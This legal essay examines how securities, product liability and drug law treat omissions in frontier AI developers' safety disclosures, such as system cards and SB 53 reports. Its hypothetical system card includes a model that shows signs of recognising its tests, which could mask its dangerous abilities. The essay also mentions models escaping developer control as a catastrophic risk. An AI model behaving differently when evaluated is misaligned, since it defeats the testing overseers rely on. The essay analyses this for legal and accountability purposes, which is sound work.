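# Misleading Omissions in AI Developers' Safety Disclosures: What Securities, Product Liability and Drug Law Would Require

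## Misleading omissions and the safety documents AI developers publish

A misleading omission occurs when someone leaves another person with a false belief by not revealing a fact. Lawyers have long accepted that people can deceive without lying, by choosing what to leave out. They disagree on how far the idea goes, partly because everyone leaves out most facts most of the time and no court could punish that. Securities, product liability and drug law developed to address different problems (cheated investors, injured users and dangerous medicines) and set different limits, so a company that omits a fact can be liable under one but not another.

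Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, test those models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems or helping someone make a biological weapon, and publish accounts of the results. Outsiders can rarely repeat the tests, so they depend on what the developer chose to write down. California made parts of this practice a legal obligation with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence on which governments can base later policy. Under this approach, the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies then check that evidence. The scheme depends on disclosures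 without hidden gaps, and therefore on how the law treats omissions.

### Lies, half-truths and silence

Suppose a boy eats a whole cake while his parents are out. If he tells them he had no dessert, he makes a misstatement, which is a false statement. If he tells them he had some dessert, he tells a half-truth, which is literally true but misleading because it leaves out a fact his parents would need to understand it. If he never mentions dessert, his silence is a pure omission, because he has made no statement that it could render misleading. The cake example comes from the Supreme Court of the United States in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024), a unanimous decision on securities fraud. The Court also gave an example of a half-truth from contract law, in which a landowner tells a buyer that two new roads may run near the property but doesn't mention a possible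 third road that would cut it in half.

Half-truths and pure omissions are harder to tell apart in commerce because silence can imply a claim. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that polices unfair and deceptive business practices, addressed this problem in a case about International Harvester tractors. The FTC (1984) treated half-truths as deceptive, citing advertising for Geritol, a tonic whose maker promised relief from tiredness without adding that tiredness usually has causes other than a lack of the vitamins and iron in the bottle. The commissioners also found some silences deceptive, as when sellers offered abridged books without marking them as abridged, or rebuilt television tubes without mentioning the used parts inside. Buyers assume that a book is complete and that a tube that looks new is new, so offering either for sale implies that it is. On the same reasoning,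 the maker of a car with a top speed of 35 miles per hour would have to tell buyers about that limit.

The commissioners used the term "pure omission" only for silence that carries no particular meaning, and they declined to call it deceptive. (Forty years later the justices in *Macquarie* defined the term almost identically, as saying nothing "in circumstances that do not give any particular meaning to" the silence.) Their first reason was that consumers can be mistaken about anything, and there is no limit to the facts that some buyer might want to know. The opinion mentions the sodium content of canned beans and the canner's policy on trade with Chile. A seller who had to correct every possible mistake would have to fill each advertisement with disclaimers. Their second reason was that a seller who says nothing has often not made a decision to stay silent. The FTC can presume that a company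 made a false claim on purpose and that stopping it will help consumers, but mere silence does not support that presumption.

On some International Harvester tractors, hot gasoline could shoot out of the tank when the driver loosened the cap. The company had notice of the danger by 1963 but gave no effective warning until 1980. The record showed twelve accidents with injuries, one of them fatal, among about 1.3 million tractors over more than forty years. The FTC commissioners held that, because the risk was so low, selling the tractors without a warning did not imply a false claim that they were reasonably safe, and so was not deceptive. They still found Harvester liable for unfairness, a separate ground that requires the FTC to weigh the injuries against the cost of preventing them. Harvester's eventual warning campaign had cost about $2.8 million, which the commissioners thought was small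 compared with the burns it could have prevented.

So a pure omission can be unlawful without being deceptive, though the case against it is harder to make. Deception law alone may not deal with the worst AI risks, because they combine a low or unknown probability with very severe consequences, the same pattern that kept the tractor case out of deception law.

### Duty and materiality

Whether a missing fact can make a company liable comes down to a duty to speak and to the importance of the fact.

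A duty to disclose is a legal obligation to reveal a fact whether or not one has spoken about the subject. Statutes create some of these duties. For instance, a company with publicly traded shares must describe known trends that are reasonably likely to affect its revenue. Other duties come from a relationship, such as the one between a manufacturer and the people who use its products. Speaking about a subject creates a narrower obligation not to mislead by leaving out related facts. The landowner did not have to mention any roads, but once he mentioned two, he had to disclose the third.

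The Supreme Court held in *Macquarie* that a company does not necessarily deceive anyone by breaking a duty to disclose. If a company leaves a required item out of a report, the regulator can pursue it for breaking the reporting rule. But under the main rule against securities fraud, investors can sue over the omission only if it makes something the company did state misleading.

A fact is material if it matters enough to the person the law protects that leaving it out can make the speaker liable. In its policy statement on deception, the FTC (1983) treats information as material if it is likely to affect a consumer's choice or conduct, and it treats claims and omissions that significantly involve health or safety as material. Under other laws, materiality depends on what matters to an investor or a regulator, so the same fact can be material under one law and not another. A skipped hacking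 test could matter a great deal to a hospital that runs the model on its own network, while a shareholder might reasonably consider it unimportant, at least until something goes wrong.

Whether a company must disclose a fact and whether that fact is important are separate questions. A company can have a duty to report a fact that turns out to be trivial. It can also legally withhold a very important fact if it has no duty to reveal it and nothing it did say touches on the subject. Much of the disagreement between branches of law concerns that second situation.

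### Where developers speak about safety

Developers began writing about the dangers of their models before any statute required it. The California Legislature found in *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) that the major companies already published safety policies voluntarily, but that not all of the reporting was consistent or sufficient. These documents, some voluntary and some required by law, differ considerably in audience and detail.

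A frontier AI framework is a developer's published policy on how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines that risk, roughly, as a foreseeable danger that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A model could do this, for example, by helping to make a weapon or by escaping its developer's control. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework, follow it, review it every year and explain any material change within 30 days. A framework mostly describes process, such as which abilities the company looks for, what level of ability triggers extra safeguards, and who signs off on a release.

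A system card is the report that a developer issues with a new model, describing its tests, risks and safeguards. SB 53 requires a "transparency report" at release and allows a system card to serve as one. Every frontier developer must give basic information such as the release date and intended uses. Large frontier developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The public is most likely to read about test results in this document. The developer may redact trade secrets or details that would endanger security, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as the reasons for secrecy allow, so readers can at least see that something is missing.

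Developers send two kinds of filing to state officials instead of publishing them. They must report a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control over a model that injures someone, to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Large developers must also send that office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. Internal use matters because a company may use a model for some time before giving outsiders access, or never release it. California exempts both kinds of filing from its public records law.

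New York's version, the RAISE Act, takes effect in January 2027 and shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours. Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed a third such law in July 2026, which also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, single out the audit requirement as going well beyond the other two states' laws. The audit and framework obligations begin only in January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). All three laws center on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes. California's SB 53 requires public transparency reports, whereas developers make comparable disclosures directly to regulators under the EU AI Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California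 Enacts Broad AI Safety Measure* (2025).

A company that offers shares to the public issues a prospectus and then annual reports, which describe the risks to its business for investors. Its executives also write blog posts, give interviews and speak at conferences, though no law requires them to. These informal statements may well reach more people than any of the filings.

| Document | Who reads it | Law that requires it |
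|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | Anyone, on the developer's website | SB 53 (California); RAISE Act (New York, from 2027) |
| System card | Anyone, on the developer's website | SB 53; RAISE Act |
| Critical safety incident report | State officials | SB 53; RAISE Act |
| Periodic summary of risks from internal use | State officials, in confidence | SB 53; the RAISE Act has a similar filing |
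| Prospectus | People deciding whether to buy newly offered shares | Securities Act of 1933 |
| Annual report | Shareholders and the Securities and Exchange Commission | Securities Exchange Act of 1934 |
| Blog posts and interviews | Anyone | None |

One company writes all of these documents about the same models, so a reader can compare them. In *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk*, Pao, Brien and Quinn (2026), three lawyers who advise companies on this problem, cite the case of Cruise, the self-driving car business of General Motors. In October 2023 a Cruise car struck a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise publicly suggested that the car had stopped on impact, without mentioning that it had dragged her. The company also had to describe the accident to federal and state regulators, and the full account reached the public only after California suspended its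 permit. Investors sued, and in March 2025 a federal court compared the company's public statements with the regulatory record, found the gaps large enough to support an allegation of fraud, and let the key claims proceed.

Pao and colleagues expect AI incident reports to become the same sort of yardstick. They make a similar point about a Connecticut law that requires large developers to send their officers and directors a quarterly summary of the risks employees have reported anonymously. Outsiders don't ordinarily receive the summary, but in a lawsuit it could show what a developer's leaders knew when they reassured the public.

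### A system card with three gaps

A made-up case makes it easier to compare the branches of law. A large frontier developer releases a new model with a system card that includes the sentence "Safety testing found no dangerous cyber capability." The sentence is literally true, because none of the developer's tests found one. But when the developer published the card, it left out three facts it knew.

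- Fact A: the developer had planned five cyber tests and skipped two of them to meet the launch date.
- Fact B: in the three tests that did run, the model often showed signs of recognising that it was being tested.
- Fact C: a biology test gave a worrying result, and the card contains nothing about biology.

Fact A looks most like the example of the boy who admits to some dessert. Someone who reads "safety testing" will probably take it to mean the testing the developer thought necessary, which was five tests. A defender of the card could answer that the sentence gives no number and promises no particular programme. That is true, but the same defence would excuse what the boy said.

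Fact B is a harder case because it does not change the list of tests but weakens the conclusion a reader would draw from them. A model that recognises a test may behave differently than it would in ordinary use, so a poor result on a hacking test could mean that the model lacks the skill or that it did not show it. The developer has reported what it found and left out a reason to doubt the finding. The strength of that reason is open to dispute, since signs that a model recognised a test do not prove that it changed its behaviour. The argument over B is therefore as much about materiality as about half-truths.

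Fact C, the biology result, does not make the sentence about cyber capability any less accurate. Leaving it out appears to be a pure omission, yet it may be the most alarming of the three facts. The argument that the omission is deceptive relies on the FTC's treatment of abridged books. If readers take a system card to be a complete account of the serious risks a developer found, then publishing one without the biology result implies a false claim, much as selling a shortened novel without a notice does. If they take it to be a selection of results the company chose to share, the omission implies nothing. Readers' expectations may well be shifting, now that statutes prescribe part of what a system card must contain.

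Securities law lets the developer omit any of the three facts unless the omission makes something it did state misleading to investors. That exception could apply to A and perhaps B, but probably not C. Product liability law requires a maker to warn users of dangers it knew or should have known about, so a biology hazard can require a warning even though the card never mentioned biology. A drug company must give its regulator the whole safety record, and a developer under the same rule would have to report all three facts, whatever its card said. The frontier AI laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and add a limited set of reporting duties. Whether omitting A or B violates these laws depends on how a court reads the card's one sentence, and omitting C violates them only if one of the reporting duties covers it.

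## Securities law: silence is lawful unless it makes a statement misleading

Investors who think a company deceived them usually sue under Rule 10b-5, which the US securities regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), wrote in the 1940s. Part (b) of the rule, published in the Code of Federal Regulations as *Employment of manipulative and deceptive devices*, makes it unlawful, in connection with buying or selling a security, to make "any untrue statement of a material fact" or to omit a material fact "necessary in order to make the statements made ...". The rule therefore covers half-truths as well as misstatements. It binds any person and applies to any security, so a developer that sells shares privately to a few venture funds has to obey it too.

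Nothing in the rule mentions private lawsuits, but courts have long held that it implies a right to sue. An investor must prove:

- a misstatement or half-truth about a material fact;
- scienter, meaning intent to deceive or, in most courts, recklessness;
- a connection with the purchase or sale of a security;
- reliance on the misstatement or half-truth;
- a financial loss;
- a causal link between the deception and the loss, usually a fall in the share price when the truth came out.

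When shares trade on an efficient market, courts presume that the price reflected the false information, so a shareholder can show reliance on a system card she never opened. Courts also read "in connection with" loosely enough to include most public statements that investors would be likely to use, even if the company wrote them for engineers. But the only private plaintiffs who can sue are those who bought or sold the shares, so a hospital that suffers an attack by the model has no claim under this rule. The SEC can also enforce the rule, and doesn't have to prove reliance or loss.

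### Macquarie and the fuel oil

Macquarie Infrastructure owned a subsidiary that stored bulk liquids, including No. 6 fuel oil, which is about 3% sulphur. In 2016 the UN's shipping agency capped the sulphur in ships' fuel at 0.5% from 2020. Macquarie didn't discuss the cap in its public offering documents. In February 2018 it announced that customers had contracted for less storage, partly because the market for No. 6 fuel oil was declining, and its share price fell by about 41%. Moab Partners, an investor, sued, alleging that No. 6 fuel oil was the subsidiary's largest single product and that Macquarie had hidden a near-ban on most of the oil's use.

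Moab relied on the duty to describe known trends, which comes from Item 303 of Regulation S-K, the SEC's list of what companies must disclose. The federal appeals court in New York accepted that breaking this duty was enough for a fraud claim, even if the company had made no misleading statement. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, had already held the opposite in a case about Nvidia.

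Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for a unanimous Supreme Court, sided with the Ninth Circuit, mainly because of the rule's wording. The rule covers omissions that make "the statements made" misleading, so a court has to find a statement before it can ask what was missing from it. She also compared the rule with Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, in which Congress imposed liability for leaving out required facts. Neither Congress nor the SEC had put similar language in the fraud provisions, and the justices took the difference to be deliberate.

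Moab also argued that because investors know Item 303 requires companies to report every known trend, a report that mentions no sulphur cap implies that the company knows of no such problem. The FTC reasoned similarly about abridged books. The justices rejected Moab's argument without asking what investors actually assume. They reasoned that it would make every omission of a required fact a half-truth, leave the words "statements made" with no effect, and turn a rule against fraud into a rule about disclosure.

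The justices did not decide what counts as a statement, when a statement is a half-truth, or whether parts (a) and (c) of the rule, which forbid schemes to defraud and fraudulent courses of business, could apply to a pure omission. An investor who could show that a company hid a fact as part of a wider plan might still have a claim under those parts.

### The stricter rule for share offerings

A company that wants to sell shares to the public must first file a registration statement. Section 11 makes the company liable if the statement contains a material misstatement or half-truth, or if it omits a material fact "required to be stated therein", language that Sotomayor found missing from Rule 10b-5. A pure omission can therefore violate Section 11, provided some rule required the company to disclose the fact.

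Buyers don't have to prove scienter. The company that issued the shares is liable even for an honest mistake, while its directors and underwriters can avoid liability by showing that they investigated with reasonable care. Buyers generally don't have to prove reliance either, and defendants have to show that something else caused the fall in price. But the claim covers only the registration statement, and only buyers who can trace their shares to it can sue.

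The SEC's lists determine what the company is "required" to state, and no item in Regulation S-K is specific to safety tests of AI models. Two general items could apply: Item 303, on known trends, and Item 105, which requires a discussion of the material factors that make an investment risky. In May 2026 the SEC proposed lighter disclosure for about 80% of public companies, and at least five years of it for every newly listed company whatever its size, as Dunshee (2026), a lawyer at Cooley, explains. A large AI developer would therefore qualify on the day it went public. However, the proposal would reduce requirements on executive pay, audits of internal controls and the number of years of accounts, so a developer's duty to describe its material risks would remain mostly intact.

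The SEC also proposed to rescind its 2024 climate disclosure rules, which never took effect. Dunshee points out that the general items would still require companies to report climate risks that are material to them. AI safety risks are already covered only by those items. None of these proposals was final as of June 2026.

### "We believe our safeguards are adequate"

Much of what developers write about safety is opinion, and the leading case on opinions is *Omnicare*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2015. Omnicare, which supplied medicines to nursing homes, wrote in a registration statement that it believed its contracts complied with the law. The federal government later sued it over alleged kickbacks from drug makers, and pension funds that had bought shares sued under Section 11.

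Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the Court, held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. She added that a reasonable investor may take an opinion to imply something about how the speaker reached it. A company misleads by omission if it declares its conduct lawful without having asked a lawyer, or after its lawyers advised the opposite. But investors don't expect every fact to support an opinion. If six senior lawyers approved the conduct and one junior lawyer had doubts, the company need not disclose the junior lawyer's doubts. Kagan also expected investors to read an opinion in light of the hedges around it and the customs of the industry.

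A developer that writes "we believe our safeguards are adequate" implies that it seriously examined them. If it ran no tests, or if its own safety team had concluded that the safeguards would fail, the sentence is a half-truth even if the executives who approved it were sincere. If only one tester out of twenty disagreed, the sentence is probably not a half-truth. An investor must identify particular facts about what the company examined or knew, which is difficult because those facts are in the company's own files.

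Lower courts apply the same test to claims under Rule 10b-5. In the Ninth Circuit's *Oakland County Voluntary Employees' Beneficiary Association v. Tesla Inc* (2025), investors alleged that Elon Musk had misled them about when Tesla's cars would drive themselves. The court classified at least four of his eight predictions as opinions, and found that the investors had not adequately alleged that Musk disbelieved those opinions or that the opinions were misleading by omission.

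In August 2025, a federal judge dismissed a suit over claims that GitLab, a maker of software development tools, had made about its AI features, partly because the company's statements were full of phrases such as "we believe" and "we feel". In *2025's Defining AI Securities Litigation*, Pao, Waxman and Piroli (2026) call these qualifiers an effective defensive tool. That seems right about GitLab but risky as general advice. Under *Omnicare*, "we believe" protects a speaker who turns out to be wrong, but not one who hides the lack of any basis for the belief. The GitLab investors had little evidence on that point, since the three former employees they cited did not identify any feature that underperformed.

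### Vague praise and checkable claims

Courts excuse puffery, which is praise or assurance too vague to prove true or false, because they assume no reasonable investor relies on it. In a typical example from 2022, the Ninth Circuit found that a dental company's description of China as a "great growth market" was not actionable. *When AI Puffery Becomes Actionable Securities Fraud* (Polek, 2026) uses this case, among others, to introduce the doctrine.

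In a case about Upstart, a lender that uses an AI model to judge borrowers, a federal court in Ohio treated the remark that the model was a "fairly magical thing" as loose optimism. It allowed claims over statements that the model had a "significant advantage" over traditional models based on credit scores and could respond "very dynamically" to changes in the economy, according to Bloomberg Government's *Overpromising Gen AI's Abilities Creates a Pitfall for Companies* (2025). Neither phrase is precise, but an analyst could check both against loan data. By that standard, a developer's claim that "we complete every test in our framework before release" is a statement of fact, while "we take safety extremely seriously" is puffery.

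A 2025 ruling in the investors' suit over Cruise's self-driving cars suggests that technical language carries extra legal risk. The judge dismissed claims about the phrase "fully driverless" but let claims about "Level 4 autonomy", which means nearly the same thing, survive a challenge over whether the statements were false. At that early stage, she couldn't tell whether the cars met the engineering standard behind the term. A developer that writes "the model is below the second threshold in our framework" may therefore be more exposed than one that writes "the model is safe", even though the threshold statement is far more useful to a reader.

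Polek, who works for a consultancy, doubts that investors ignore loose talk about AI as thoroughly as the doctrine assumes. She cites a 2025 study of annual reports that found unusual share price gains after companies made their first substantive disclosures about AI. Because those disclosures were substantive, the study suggests that investors reward credible detail. The courts assume roughly the same, so the study supports the distinction more than it undermines it.

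### Warning of what has already happened

A risk factor is a passage in a securities filing that warns investors of something that could go wrong. It can be a half-truth if the problem has already occurred.

In March 2018 Google discovered that a software flaw had exposed the private data of users of its social network, Google+. Its parent company, Alphabet, had already warned investors that such failures could harm its business. Alphabet told them in its next two quarterly reports that its risk factors had not materially changed, and did not mention the flaw. The Ninth Circuit held in 2021 that investors could sue, because a warning that something may happen can mislead when the company knows it has already happened.

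The same court went further in a 2023 case about Facebook, which had warned that improper access to users' data could damage its reputation and business. Facebook already knew that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained such data improperly. It argued that its warning was still accurate because no harm to the business had yet appeared. A divided panel held that presenting the improper access itself as hypothetical was enough to mislead.

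The Supreme Court agreed to review the decision and heard argument in November 2024. About two weeks later it dismissed the case as "improvidently granted", meaning the justices decided they should not have taken it, and gave no reasons. The Ninth Circuit's ruling therefore binds federal courts only in the western states of that circuit, including California, where several of the largest AI developers have their headquarters. The federal appeals court for Ohio and nearby states had been much less receptive to such a claim in 2015, reasoning in an unpublished case about Yum! Brands that risk factors concern the future and don't describe what has or hasn't happened.

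### State of mind and predictions

An investor who finds a half-truth must still show scienter, meaning intent to deceive or some form of recklessness. Under the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, she must do so in her complaint, before she can demand any documents from the company. The complaint must set out facts from which a reasonable person would find the inference of fraud at least as strong as any innocent explanation. In the Ninth Circuit, recklessness counts only if it is deliberate and an extreme departure from ordinary care.

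The Tesla investors failed on this too. They argued that Musk was closely involved in engineering the self-driving system and must have known its problems. The Ninth Circuit found that they hadn't connected his involvement to any particular information that made his statements misleading. Tesla had also repeatedly warned investors that the technology was complex and might arrive late, which the judges thought weakened any suspicion of fraud. The ruling isn't binding precedent, but the panel refused to reconsider it in January 2026, according to Mealey's *9th Circuit Won't Rehear Case Alleging Tesla Misled About Self-Driving Technology* (2026). The court's reasoning favors AI developers, since almost all of them publish warnings about uncertainty.

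The 1995 statute also created a safe harbour for forward-looking statements, such as forecasts and plans. A company is not liable in a private suit for a prediction if it labels the statement as a prediction and includes meaningful warnings. An earlier Tesla case concerned a target of making 5,000 cars a week. The Ninth Circuit held that the safe harbour protected the target even though factory staff had told Musk it was unreasonable, according to Davis Polk's *Ninth Circuit affirms dismissal of securities class action against Tesla* (2021). The safe harbour doesn't cover statements about the present or the past. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. also held in 2015 that a warning isn't "meaningful" if it describes a problem that already exists as only possible.

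First-time issuers don't get the safe harbour. Under the U.S. Code's *Application of safe harbor for forward-looking statements*, it applies only to companies that already report to the SEC, and a parallel section of the Code excludes statements made in connection with an initial public offering. First-time issuers can still use the older, judge-made "bespeaks caution" doctrine, under which sufficient warnings can protect a company from liability for a prediction. Venable's *Forward-Looking Statements* (2024) says the doctrine is open to private and public companies alike. Most companies going public don't seem to find it reassuring. Rose, in *SPAC Mergers, IPOs, and the PSLRA's Safe Harbor*, observes that they do not share their projections, and links this to the exclusion.

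### Why the law tolerates silence

The best argument for the securities approach is that it targets deception and leaves the rest of a company's information alone. A judge can compare a statement with a missing fact and decide whether the omission makes the statement misleading. If silence alone were fraud, the judge would have to decide which of thousands of unpublished facts the company should have disclosed. The judge would also be deciding after something had gone wrong, when the importance of one of those facts had become obvious. Companies also have good reasons to keep some information private. For example, an AI developer that published everything it learned from a hacking test might teach people how to hack.

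Longer disclosures can also be harder for readers to use. In *SEC Chair Atkins Discusses the Rise of Texas as a Delaware Rival*, a February 2026 speech, SEC chairman Paul Atkins recalled that he and his fellow commissioners expected two or three pages when they extended risk factors to annual reports in 2005. The section is now among the longest in the average report. In 2020 the SEC began to require a summary of any risk section longer than fifteen pages, and many companies kept the long version and added a summary. Atkins has suggested a rule under which companies would not commit a material omission by leaving out widely publicised events that affect most businesses.

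This history supports the worry about trivial disclosures, but it counts against the claim that the present rule prevents them. Companies wrote those pages under a law that already permits silence, largely because warnings help them in court.

A more serious objection is that the rule rewards companies for saying nothing. If one developer publishes a system card with a careful but incomplete account of its cyber tests and another publishes no card, investors can sue the first over what it left out but have no claim against the second. Sotomayor's example of a pure omission is a company that never files the required discussion of its business. Moab warned that the Court would be giving "broad immunity" to companies that hide what they are supposed to disclose. The Supreme Court answered that half-truth suits and SEC enforcement remained available.

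That answer works for a fuel oil business, because Item 303 required it to report known trends and the SEC could enforce that rule. It works less well for AI safety, where the SEC has no specific reporting rule to enforce and developers' safety statements were voluntary until recently. SB 53 has weakened the objection by requiring large developers to publish something, but they can comply in vague terms, and the cases above give them a reason to. Pao and colleagues expect companies to start describing their AI more broadly and less precisely, which they call unfortunate but foreseeable. The objection is largely right for safety documents, because the securities rule makes a vague statement less legally risky than a specific but incomplete one.

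### The system card of a listed company

Suppose the developer in the example is a listed company and posts its card online with the sentence "Safety testing found no dangerous cyber capability." The safe harbour would not protect the developer, because the sentence reports a past result. Puffery is a weak defence, since anyone with the test records could check the claim. The developer might argue that the sentence is an opinion because "dangerous" is a matter of judgement, but under *Omnicare* a court would still ask what testing it was based on.

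Fact A, the two skipped tests, very probably makes the sentence a half-truth, because readers would assume that the developer had done the testing it thought necessary, and it had not. The reason for skipping the tests also helps the investor show scienter, since the developer dropped them to meet a launch date and not because they were redundant, which would have been an innocent explanation. She would still need to show that someone responsible for the card knew, for instance through an email about the shortened schedule. She would also have to persuade the court that two skipped tests mattered to people who buy shares, and I expect a developer's lawyers would fight hardest on that point.

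Fact B, the model's signs of recognising the tests, supports a weaker claim. The claim depends largely on what the developer's own evaluators made of those signs. If they wrote that the results could not be trusted, leaving out their view would mislead, as it would for the lawyers who told Omnicare's hypothetical company that its conduct was unlawful. If they looked into the signs and concluded that the scores would have been much the same, the developer can compare the signs to the doubts of the one junior lawyer in Omnicare. Industry custom also counts, so the omission would look worse if rival developers routinely reported such signs. Without a damaging internal document, the claim would probably fail on scienter, because the developer could plausibly have been unsure what the signs meant.

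Fact C, the biology result, is a pure omission, and Rule 10b-5(b) doesn't cover it. An investor could argue that because SB 53 requires large developers to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, a card that doesn't mention biology implies that nothing worrying turned up. But Moab made the same argument about a different disclosure rule, and the justices rejected it.

The investor would do better to look for a statement elsewhere. The developer may have promised in its framework to publish the results of all its tests for catastrophic risk, or an executive may have told an interviewer that testing had raised no serious concerns. The developer may also have warned in its annual report that future models "could" help someone make a biological weapon. If the biology test showed that the current model already had some of this ability, the warning resembles Facebook's, and in the Ninth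 Circuit it could be a half-truth. The developer would reply that a worrying test result is only evidence of an ability, whereas Facebook knew that the improper access had happened. A court could reasonably accept that reply if the result was ambiguous.

### The same facts in a prospectus

Section 11 applies only to the registration statement, so it does not cover a card on the developer's website. It would cover the sentence about cyber capability if the developer were going public and copied that sentence into its prospectus.

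The claim over fact A becomes much stronger, since buyers no longer have to prove what anyone knew or intended. An executive's sincere belief that all five tests had run would not be a defence for the company. A claim over fact B also becomes realistic, because the innocent explanation that would probably defeat it under Rule 10b-5 rebuts scienter, which buyers don't have to prove. They would still have to show that the signs of test recognition were material and that leaving them out made the sentence misleading. *Omnicare* helps them a little, as Kagan reasoned that investors expect more care from a formal filing than from an offhand remark.

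A claim based on Fact C goes from a near-certain loss to an open question. Buyers could argue that Item 105 or Item 303 required the developer to disclose the result, for example because it was likely to delay a major product or force the developer to restrict sales. The argument would be strong if executives had discussed such consequences before the offering, and weak if engineers had fixed the problem within a week by adding a safeguard. The rule Atkins has floated would not help the developer, since an unpublished result from its own laboratory is not a publicised event that affects most companies.

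The developer's lawyers could avoid most of the trouble over A and B by deleting the sentence about cyber testing from the prospectus. Buyers would then have to argue that, even without that sentence, the SEC's general items required the company to disclose the skipped tests and the signs of test recognition. That argument is harder to make for either fact than for the biology result.

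## Product liability: a maker must warn of risks it knew or should have known

Unlike securities law, which protects people who trade shares, product liability law protects people injured by a product, even if the maker told them nothing false. Their main claim over missing information is failure to warn, which doesn't require them to show that the omission made one of the maker's statements misleading. A farmer burned by an International Harvester tractor could have sued the company without arguing that selling the tractor implied it was safe.

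### From a foreseeable risk to an injury

Product liability in the United States is mostly state law and varies by state. Courts often start from the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), a summary of case law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Under section 2(c), a product is defective if reasonable instructions or warnings could have reduced its foreseeable risks of harm and leaving them out makes the product "not reasonably safe". The seller is liable for harm caused by the defect, so a claimant must prove that the risk was foreseeable, that the maker failed to give a reasonable warning, and that this failure caused an injury.

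Courts judge foreseeability by what an expert would have known. A federal appeals court applied that standard in 1973 in the case of Clarence Borel, an insulation worker with asbestos disease, and reasoned that a manufacturer must keep up with the science and test what it sells. The Restatement's commentary likewise treats a seller as knowing whatever reasonable testing would have revealed. A company that never looked for a problem has a decent defence to securities fraud, since it can hardly have meant to hide what it didn't know, but that ignorance doesn't help it in a failure-to-warn case if a competent expert would have looked.

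A maker doesn't have to warn of obvious or widely known dangers, and its warnings must suit the people who will read them. California, where many families have sued chatbot makers, has two versions of the claim. In negligence, the jury decides whether a reasonably careful company would have warned. In strict liability, the claimant need only show that the risk was known or knowable from the best science of the time, and the company's reasons for staying silent don't matter. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, plead both versions in *Raine v. OpenAI, First Amended Complaint*.

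Causation is often the hardest element to prove. The claimant must show that a warning would have changed what happened. In Florida, for example, someone who never read the label or already knew of the danger loses. Courts in some states ease this burden by presuming that a user would have heeded a good warning. The harm must normally be to a person or to property other than the product itself. An injury to a patient when a hospital's systems fail would qualify, but the hospital's lost revenue alone probably would not.

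The duty can continue after the sale. Under section 10 of the Restatement, a seller must warn later if it learns, or should have learned, of a substantial risk, provided that:

- it can identify the people at risk, who are probably unaware of the danger;
- it can reach them with a warning they can act on;
- the risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them.

Not every state has adopted this duty. It suits AI developers that run their models on their own servers unusually well, because they know who their customers are and can message all of them quickly. A toaster maker can't do that, and neither can a developer whose model people download and run themselves.

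### Who has to receive the warning

A maker doesn't always have to warn the person who gets hurt. Under the learned intermediary rule, drug companies can generally warn the doctor and leave the doctor to advise the patient. The sophisticated user rule excuses a maker from warning professionals about dangers their trade already understands. In 2008 the California Supreme Court applied it against an air-conditioning technician trained to handle refrigerants, who said nobody had warned him that heating one could produce a poisonous gas. In 2016 the same court let suppliers of raw materials rely on a knowledgeable buyer to pass a warning on, if that reliance was reasonable.

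A frontier developer sells much of its output to companies that build products on its model. It could argue that a buyer such as a hospital software firm understands AI well enough to warn its own customers. That argument is sound for familiar problems, like models inventing facts, but weak for anything the developer learned in private testing, because the buyer can't warn customers about a danger it doesn't know about.

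Failure-to-warn claims are a poor fit for injured bystanders. Florida and California both let bystanders sue over defective products, but a warning protects them only if the user reads it and takes more care. A warning achieves nothing if the user means to do harm. Stein-Erik Soelberg, for example, killed his 83-year-old mother and then himself. His estate sued OpenAI, claiming that ChatGPT had fed his delusions, and his mother's estate has a separate suit. In April 2026 a federal judge let the son's case run alongside the state litigation. He noted that failure to warn turns on the specific risks the company knew about, which may differ for self-harm and harm to others, as reported in Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). A company might therefore have had to warn of the risk behind one death but not the other. OpenAI has also asked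 a court to dismiss a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

### When a regulator has approved the label

A company can tell the jury that it followed the safety rules, but under the Restatement the jury can still find it liable. Complying with SB 53 would therefore help a developer's defence but not guarantee that it succeeds. Federal law, by contrast, can override a state claim altogether (preemption).

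In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court held that a drug maker can be liable under state law for an inadequate warning even if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the label. Diana Levine, a musician, lost her forearm after an injection of the nausea drug Phenergan reached an artery. FDA rules let companies strengthen a warning without waiting for permission, so Wyeth could have complied with both federal and Vermont law. Federal law would override the claim only if there was "clear evidence" that the FDA would have rejected the stronger warning. In *Merck v. Albrecht* (2019), the Court held that the FDA must have told the company that it would not approve the warning. The company must also have fully informed the FDA of the reasons for the warning, so a drug maker that held back some of the data supporting it can't use this defence.

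*Buckman* (2001) limits what patients can do about such concealment. People injured by bone screws argued that a consultant had lied to the FDA to get the screws onto the market. The justices held that federal law blocks state claims of fraud on the agency, because the agency has its own powers to punish such fraud. They also worried that companies, fearing later lawsuits, would send the agency large numbers of documents it had not asked for.

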